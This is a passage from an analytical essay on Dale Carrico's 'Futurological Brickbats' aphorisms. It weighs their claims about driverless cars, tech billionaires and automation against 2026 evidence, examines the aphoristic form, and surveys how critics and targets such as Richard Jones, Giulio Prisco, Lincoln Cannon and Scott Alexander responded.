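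The cars also seem to be safer than human drivers. Waymo's own analysis of 271 million miles, quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), estimates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. Waymo has an interest in publishing such a number, so an independent study is more persuasive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo over about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

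The comparison took some work, because human drivers don't report many of their crashes. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* adds that Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and other companies do not, so nobody can calculate how often their cars crash. Waymo's record is good, but other driverless cars may be better or worse.

A low average can also hide a particular weakness. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of its cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101, and that a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. The department had already imposed a restriction after similar incidents in May, and called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard.

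Waymo then stopped all freeway rides but kept its taxis running on city streets. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists five areas that had offered freeway rides: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. So the cars work in some places and on some roads, and a public agency can still send them back for improvement. They are more than a passing fad, but they fall short of the conquest that the futurists in the joke announce.

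The other two products have found narrower uses. Manufacturers use 3D printers for prototypes, dental work and aircraft parts, but most households still buy their goods from shops. Bitcoin has attracted a lot of investment, but few people buy groceries with it. El Salvador made it legal tender in 2021 and stopped requiring businesses to accept it in 2025. Carrico was right to doubt that either would transform everyday life soon. But he joked as if a product must either succeed completely or fail, and most technologies end up somewhere in between.

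CCLIII is a better criticism of driverless cars because it applies even if they work perfectly. Carrico calls them a promise to save us from car culture by saving car culture. A driverless car still needs a road and somewhere to stop, and it still gets stuck in traffic. If it makes car travel cheaper or more pleasant, people may travel further and take fewer buses. Shared driverless taxis might instead let people give up their own cars. The result depends partly on what cities charge for road space and how good their buses are.

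Crash statistics are not evidence against this objection, but they still matter, because someone who wants fewer cars can also prefer that the remaining ones hit fewer people.

### Billionaires and their companies

Carrico expects the owners of a technology to decide what it is for. His pun "Every libertechbrotarianism rationalizes techbroverlordism" (CXLV) means that when technology executives demand freedom from government, they are asking for power over everyone else. He applies the same suspicion to software in CCLXVIII, the line about letting the AIs decide. Karpf writes that in Silicon Valley's optimistic futurism, entrepreneurs and investors make history, while citizens and regulators help by staying optimistic and keeping out of the way.

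In CXCV, Carrico sorts technology companies into those the state should prosecute for fraud and those it should nationalise as public utilities. This leaves out the many firms that sell ordinary products that work, such as accounting software. It also shows a difficulty in his wider case, because a fraudulent product does not do what it promises, while a utility is something people can hardly do without. A critic who makes both claims about AI companies needs to explain which products each claim applies to. As AI systems become more useful, the charge of fraud weakens and the argument for public control grows stronger.

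The science journalist Adam Becker made several charges much like Carrico's in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. The Science News review *Tech billionaires' vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous* describes his argument that billionaires' plans for superintelligence and life in space are implausible and divert attention from global warming, inequality and the risk of nuclear war. "Technology can't heal the world," Becker writes. "We must do it ourselves." The review does not mention Carrico, and two critics of the same people could easily arrive at the same objections separately.

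Becker also relies on the limits of current AI. He argues that chatbots will keep inventing facts until they truly understand what words refer to, and that training them on more internet text could make them worse. Models have improved since then, which makes these engineering claims risky to rely on. His political argument doesn't depend on them, because there is more reason to worry about what a handful of people will do with their machines if those machines work extremely well.

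### Who loses jobs to whom

"Nobody loses jobs to robots," Carrico writes in CCLXXII. "People lose jobs to the owners of robots." A San Francisco taxi driver with fewer passengers has lost them to Alphabet, which decided to build driverless cars and collects the fares. The line is a useful correction to talk of automation as something nobody decides. But owners do not always have a free choice. A firm that keeps its human drivers may lose its customers to a cheaper driverless rival, and in that case only a law or an agreement covering the whole trade can change the outcome.

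In Brickbat LXXIV, Carrico recalls that futurists spent decades promising that robots would free workers from toil. Instead, he says, employers kept the extra profits, and workers got worse jobs or none, followed by mobile phones that kept them at work all day. In an April 2016 Twitter thread, Carrico (2016) blamed the failure of those promises mostly on "successful right-wing anti-labor politics". He argued that without strong unions, the gains from automation went to people who were already rich, and that the futurists of the 1950s had mistaken a political problem for a technical one. He thought that organising and legislation could still spread the gains.

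A proper test of this explanation would compare how wages and working hours changed in countries that adopted similar machines but had unions of different strength. The thread contains no such comparison, but the explanation is still more promising than the idea that the proceeds from machines are distributed automatically.

American job figures for late 2026 show that employment did not suddenly collapse. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, although hiring had stalled and payrolls had fallen by 6,000 from the month before, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Todd, who thinks most people underestimated AI, agrees that it has not yet greatly affected employment.

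Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimated that construction work connected with data centres was 319,000 jobs above its previous trend, but a marketing assistant who loses her job usually cannot start work as an electrician immediately.

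The count of layoffs attributed to AI depends on what companies say. A manager may blame AI because it sounds better than falling sales, or not mention it to avoid a row. The count also leaves out people who were never hired. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that experts expected beginners to remain a small share of new hires at the largest technology companies, and some gave AI as a reason.

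These figures are not evidence for or against XCIV, in which Carrico says that treating workers as robots is a more urgent problem than replacing them with robots, and that the first prepares the way for the second. The warehouse workers in O'Sullivan's example could all keep their jobs and still have handheld devices directing them. A job is also much easier to specify for a machine once a manager has reduced it to a list of timed motions. To find out how common this is, researchers would need to look at the pace of work, pay and monitoring in particular workplaces, and at who receives the money that the machines save.

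## What does the aphoristic form do, and how did readers respond?

Carrico seldom offers that kind of evidence in a brickbat, because an aphorism has no room for it. He gives the conclusion and a joke, and readers have to supply the reasons.

### Borrowed sentences and invented words

Many of the jokes rewrite a sentence the reader already knows. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke said that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. In LXXXI Carrico turns this into "Any sufficiently advanced futurology is indistinguishable from con artistry, er, magic." The joke contains an argument that people mistake an unfamiliar machine for magic because they can't see how it works, and that they can't tell a real machine from a fake one for the same reason. CCXLIII, "Any sufficiently advanced magical thinking is indistinguishable from technology journalism," is only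 an insult to journalists, though Clarke's rhythm makes it sound like a law.

"First as futurism, then as food court" (CLXXV) depends on Karl Marx's remark that history happens twice, first as tragedy and then as farce. A reader who knows the remark can work out the complaint that grand designs for future cities tend to end up as food courts, but the line will puzzle anyone else.

Carrico also writes mock dictionary entries. In CIV he defines "vacuing" as comparing every activity to computer hacking in the hope of an insight, which drains the activity of interest. LXXVIII is a mock equation that reads "'X Changes Everything' + Elapsed Time = 'Nothing Has Changed'". Taken literally this is false, since public telephones, for example, have become hard to find. Carrico makes the sensible version of the point much later, in CCXII, where he tells futurists that everything changes something but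 nothing changes everything. The form lets him exaggerate in one aphorism and be reasonable in another, because separate aphorisms don't have to agree.

Carrico's coinages are harder to reconcile with his principles. When a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil becomes a best seller, he calls this a "credularity" (CCLXV). Yet he warns in LXV that people who coin words for the future, hoping never to be surprised by it, become easier to defraud and end up as frauds. In CLXXXIII he calls futurology "a form of masturbation resulting in neologism". He could answer that his own neologisms make fun of a sales technique. Even so, we learn no more from "credularity" about why people bought Kurzweil's book than we learn from "singularity" about what machines will do.

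The weakest aphorisms are plain abuse, such as CLV: "Singularitarians have a black hole where their brains should be." The pun is neat, because physicists believe that a black hole may contain a singularity, but it offers no argument for a believer in the Singularity to answer.

The items in the *Futurological Brickbats Anthology* also got shorter. The first ten average about 48 words and the last ten about 12. XIV, on human enhancement, fills two long paragraphs, while the series ends with "Let them eat disruption." Exceptions include the very short V and a late paragraph on military research (CCXLVIII). Carrico was using Twitter by 2013, when it allowed 140 characters a message, which may have encouraged him to write shorter items. The later items often depend on earlier ones. For example, "Futurism is the denial of futurity" (CXLVIII) means little to a reader who has followed the headnote's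 advice to skip V to VII.

### Three aphorisms at greater length

"All futurisms are finally retro-futurisms," Carrico writes in aphorism XII. On 21 July 2016, Carrico (2016) used 21 numbered tweets to explain why he thought this was true, noting that he had already declared it often. He hoped that his years of writing about futurology's corporate politics, military history and marketing had already shown it to be true.

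Carrico's explanation is that futurists reduce culture to biology, biology to computation, and history to the effects of machines. He traces these habits to a confusion between freedom and greater power to do what one already wants. For him, freedom means acting among other people who want different things. A faster phone helps its owner do what she wants but gives her no more say in how her city spends its money. A futurist can therefore promise everybody new powers and call the result progress, even if it leaves the rich and the poor where they are.

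This explains a good deal of writing about gadgets, but it does not justify the slogan's "all". For example, somebody who imagines a future with stronger unions and a shorter working week wants the present order to change. Carrico granted that his critique was more complicated than the slogan, since some futurists have liberal or socialist aims, though he thought the right could easily use them.

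LIII is a better joke: "Whenever I hear the word 'trend,' I reach for my brain." It alters a line from a Nazi-era play by Hanns Johst, usually remembered as "Whenever I hear the word culture, I reach for my revolver." In the *Existenz* essay, Carrico uses the sentence near the start of a reasoned passage. He argues that people assemble trends afterwards and then pretend to have seen them from above, as fashion authorities do, or from the future, where nobody lives. He then concedes, as the aphorism does not, that every real discipline forecasts from models. But he says trends are "narratives more than models", which invite people to identify with a story so that somebody can sell them something. Carrico, himself a rhetorician, concludes that literary scholars and rhetoricians are probably the best people to explain trends.

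The concession makes the claim much easier to defend because it exempts forecasts such as an estimate of the school places a town will need, based on its births. LIII does not distinguish that kind of forecast from a consultant's slogan.

Brickbat XCII is already a full paragraph and shares most of its wording with a passage in the essay, so length makes little difference here. But in the brickbat, Carrico says that "fraud is the common denominator" of mainstream and superlative futurology. In the journal he hedges, writing that "Something suspiciously akin to fraud would appear to be" the common denominator, which leaves room for futurists who believe what they say.

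Carrico allows for these believers elsewhere in the anthology. He writes that every futurologist is either a sucker or hoping that you are one (XXXIII), and that anyone who takes people's money by hyping the Next Big Thing is almost certainly a scam artist, even if unknowingly (LIX). The idea of an unwitting scam artist is odd, but "akin to fraud" describes such a person's conduct fairly well.

It is unclear whether Carrico wrote the blog's stronger claim or the journal's milder one first, because the anthology does not date individual items. Its rough order puts XCII in about 2012 or 2013, when he may already have been working on the essay.

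### Observation or prediction?

Carrico (2015) wrote in *Anti-Futurological Critique in a Nutshell* that futurology is a marketing practice and not a critical one. In July 2015 a reader named Justin Waters responded by reminding him of an earlier aphorism, that "the Big Database is always framing us in advance for eventual prosecution". Waters asked whether this was not also a prediction about technology, which would make the criticism apply to Carrico himself. The line is not among the brickbats, but CXXXII, on surveillance and the presumption of innocence, is similar.

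Carrico denied that he had predicted anything. He said he was describing a present situation whose implications matter now, and that reading the line as prophecy was "rather corny". For context, he quoted a recent post where he argued that companies and governments already use people's data to single them out for advertising, political harassment and possible prosecution. He also quoted the essay's passage on trends.

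The reply is partly fair. Someone who says the ice on a pond is too thin for skating is describing the ice, even though the warning is about what will happen to skaters. But if fifty people then skate across safely, the description was wrong. One could test Carrico's line in a similar way by finding out how often prosecutors use records that companies gathered before anybody was under suspicion, and whether this is becoming more common. He did not suggest a test, and the word "always" makes it hard to say what result would count against him.

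Carrico is also less generous to other people than to himself. In CXXXVII, he complains that reactionaries treat observations as predictions, while futurologists sell predictions as observations. He accused Waters of something like the first mistake, but Waters could have accused him of the second. A consultant who says that "AI is transforming the office" also uses the present tense and could make the same defense.

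Another commenter teased Carrico by quoting a *Star Trek* scene in which a robot breaks down after learning that it has made an error. Carrico joked back that anyone can relieve an apparent contradiction with "the ad hoc proposal of a well-framed distinction". His joke describes the danger in his answer to Waters well. The distinction between describing and predicting is sound, but it makes an aphorism too hard to refute if its author alone decides which sentences are descriptions. Some brickbats, however, are clearly predictions that anyone can check, such as his claim in CCLXVIII that people "will soon say" the AIs should decide.

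### Who read them

Carrico displayed seven endorsements on his blog, and only one mentions the brickbats. Paulina Borsook, a writer known for her criticism of Silicon Valley's libertarianism, told him that she loved them and that they put him "in fine company with Ambrose Bierce's Devil's Dictionary". Bierce's 1911 book consists of cynical definitions, such as "Bore, n. A person who talks when you wish him to listen." The comparison suits "vacuing" and the other mock definitions best. Many of Carrico's jokes depend on a theory, unlike Bierce's definition of a bore.

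The other six endorsements concern his writing in general. The science fiction writer Charlie Stross called it "an essential reality check" for people entranced by transhumanism, and the law professor Frank Pasquale said that Carrico's skewering of Silicon Valley's would-be saviours "never disappoints". The critic Evgeny Morozov praised a "rather close but correct reading". Some of the compliments are qualified, such as "Mean, but true" from the journalist Annalee Newitz and "Pretty breathless, but I guess it had to be said" from the novelist Bruce Sterling. Carrico chose all of them, so they show that some well-known writers enjoyed his work, but not how many other readers did.

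There is little sign that other people quoted the aphorisms. A limited web search found individual brickbats quoted only on Carrico's own blog, such as VII, which he used as the epigraph to *The Funhouse Mirror Has Two Faces* (2013). The search could easily have missed old tweets, and people often repeat a good line without crediting its author.

The readers who engaged most closely with Carrico's ideas worked from his longer prose. The physicist Richard Jones, in *Does transhumanism matter?*, drew on the *Existenz* essay and found its critique "deserving of serious attention". He agreed that there are many technologies, some advancing and some stagnating, but resisted Carrico's suspicion of progress, writing that his own life was much better than his grandparents' had been.

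In a reply to a commenter, Jones added that his grandmother grew up in rural North Wales without electricity, and that nothing in his own lifetime matched the change she saw. Carrico makes a similar point in LXXIII, where a person who sleeps from 1912 to 1962 wakes up amazed, and one who sleeps from 1962 to 2012 wakes up disappointed. Carrico's joke makes the point faster, but Jones's account gives details that a reader can check.

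Jones later included the piece in a short book, *Against Transhumanism*. The transhumanist Giulio Prisco (2016), in *Review of ‘Against Transhumanism’ by Richard Jones*, summed up that chapter as "Carrico minus insults" and expected people to take it more seriously than the original. Prisco was a frequent target and an avid reader of the blog. The insults kept him reading, and he remembered laughing for ten minutes at one run of them against himself. They also gave him a reason not to answer Carrico, who, he claimed, "sticks to personal insults" while Jones addresses technical arguments. This is unfair to the essay, but it is not surprising that people remember the insults when Carrico has published some 270 brickbats.

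### Objections from friends and targets

A writer for The New Atlantis, an American journal that is itself wary of human enhancement, thought Carrico "ill-advised" to keep calling transhumanists "Robot Cultists". The writer argued that more of them want biological enhancement than want robots, that the comparison with a cult is mostly wrong, and that repeating the phrase makes Carrico sound "as insular as his targets". But the same writer did not mind Carrico's rudeness when it came with an argument, and quoted a long, abusive passage with delight, calling it "pretty much spot-on". In that passage Carrico argues that nearly everyone would like to live in paradise, so transhumanists are not brave for wanting it, and wanting it does not bring it closer.

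One commenter defended the label, arguing that transhumanists count on superintelligent machines to deliver everything else they hope for. A supporter of cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, replied that he considered AI a delusion, so the label can't accurately describe both him and the transhumanists who count on AI.

Michael Anissimov had responded differently in 2009 by embracing the goals Carrico mocked and asking how to achieve them. He wrote that they were "seemingly inevitable" if civilisation survived, though perhaps not within our lifetimes, so "why not try?" Carrico denied that these were goals at all. He also argued in August 2009 that if "superlongevity" just means better medicine, almost everybody already supports it and nobody needs to join a movement, but if it means something else, the movement cannot claim the credibility of medical research.

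The dilemma leaves out people who agree about medicine but disagree about priorities. Someone may want a government to spend much more on the biology of ageing and less on particular diseases, and this position requires no belief in immortality. Carrico also argues that being told medicine will one day conquer death does not help anyone researching a particular illness. That seems right about laboratory research, although a distant hope can still persuade a donor to pay for it.

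Lincoln Cannon (2009), in *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies*, questioned the link between transhumanism and extreme promises. He wrote in January 2009, before the date on the anthology, so he was answering Carrico's wider critique. Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, agreed that superlative thinking is nonsensical and does practical harm. But he pointed out that some theologies have gods who are still progressing, and that a transhumanist can likewise hope for improvement without expecting perfection. He also denied that a more modest transhumanism would be reduced to Carrico's own politics of healthcare and personal choice, because it would still have the myths and the sense of beauty that move people to act. He bet that something of this sort would outlast any creed of "eloquent moderation", a phrase few readers of the brickbats would apply to Carrico.

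Carrico and Cannon disagree less than they seem to. In his answer to Anissimov, Carrico says he has no complaint about transhumanism as a "kooky poetical enterprise", and objects to religion only when it is passed off as science. Cannon's version of transhumanism might be acceptable by this standard. If so, Carrico's objection applies only to transhumanists who claim scientific authority for their hopes, and the brickbats that condemn the whole movement go too far.

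In *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2017) made a complaint about another writer that also applies to some of the brickbats. He was criticizing "Know Thy Futurist", a *Boston Review* article that sorted futurists into four groups. By Alexander's account, the writer focused on each group's sex, race, wealth and supposed sexual frustrations and never asked whether the group's beliefs about the future were true. He feared that "140-character brutal owns" were replacing arguments about technology.

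Carrico wrote many aphorisms that insult futurists. Two of them concern artificial intelligence but don't address what machines can do. In the second aphorism numbered CCI, he calls fear of superintelligent AI a conspiracy theory for "rich white tech CEOs", and in CC he says that many champions of artificial intelligence and artificial life are unintelligent and "don't have a life".

Asking who the futurists are can still be reasonable. In a post dated the day before the anthology, Carrico discussed a complaint by the biologist Athena Andreadis that every speaker listed for a Singularity conference was a white man. An organisers' representative had told her that they looked hard for qualified women and found none. The list of speakers is evidence about whose hopes and fears a picture of the future is likely to contain, which is Carrico's subject in VII, but judging whether the picture is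 accurate requires looking at the claims.

Alexander himself offers an example that supports Carrico, a 1733 novel by the Irish clergyman Samuel Madden made up of letters from the late twentieth century. By Alexander's account, Madden's 1999 has no new technology, and its inhabitants write mainly to warn the past about Catholics. The novel is a clear case of a funhouse mirror. Alexander accepts that all prediction may reflect its author's own time, but replies that it need not do so as badly as Madden's did. If some forecasts are less parochial than others, forecasters have a reason to try harder, and Carrico obscures this difference by saying "always".
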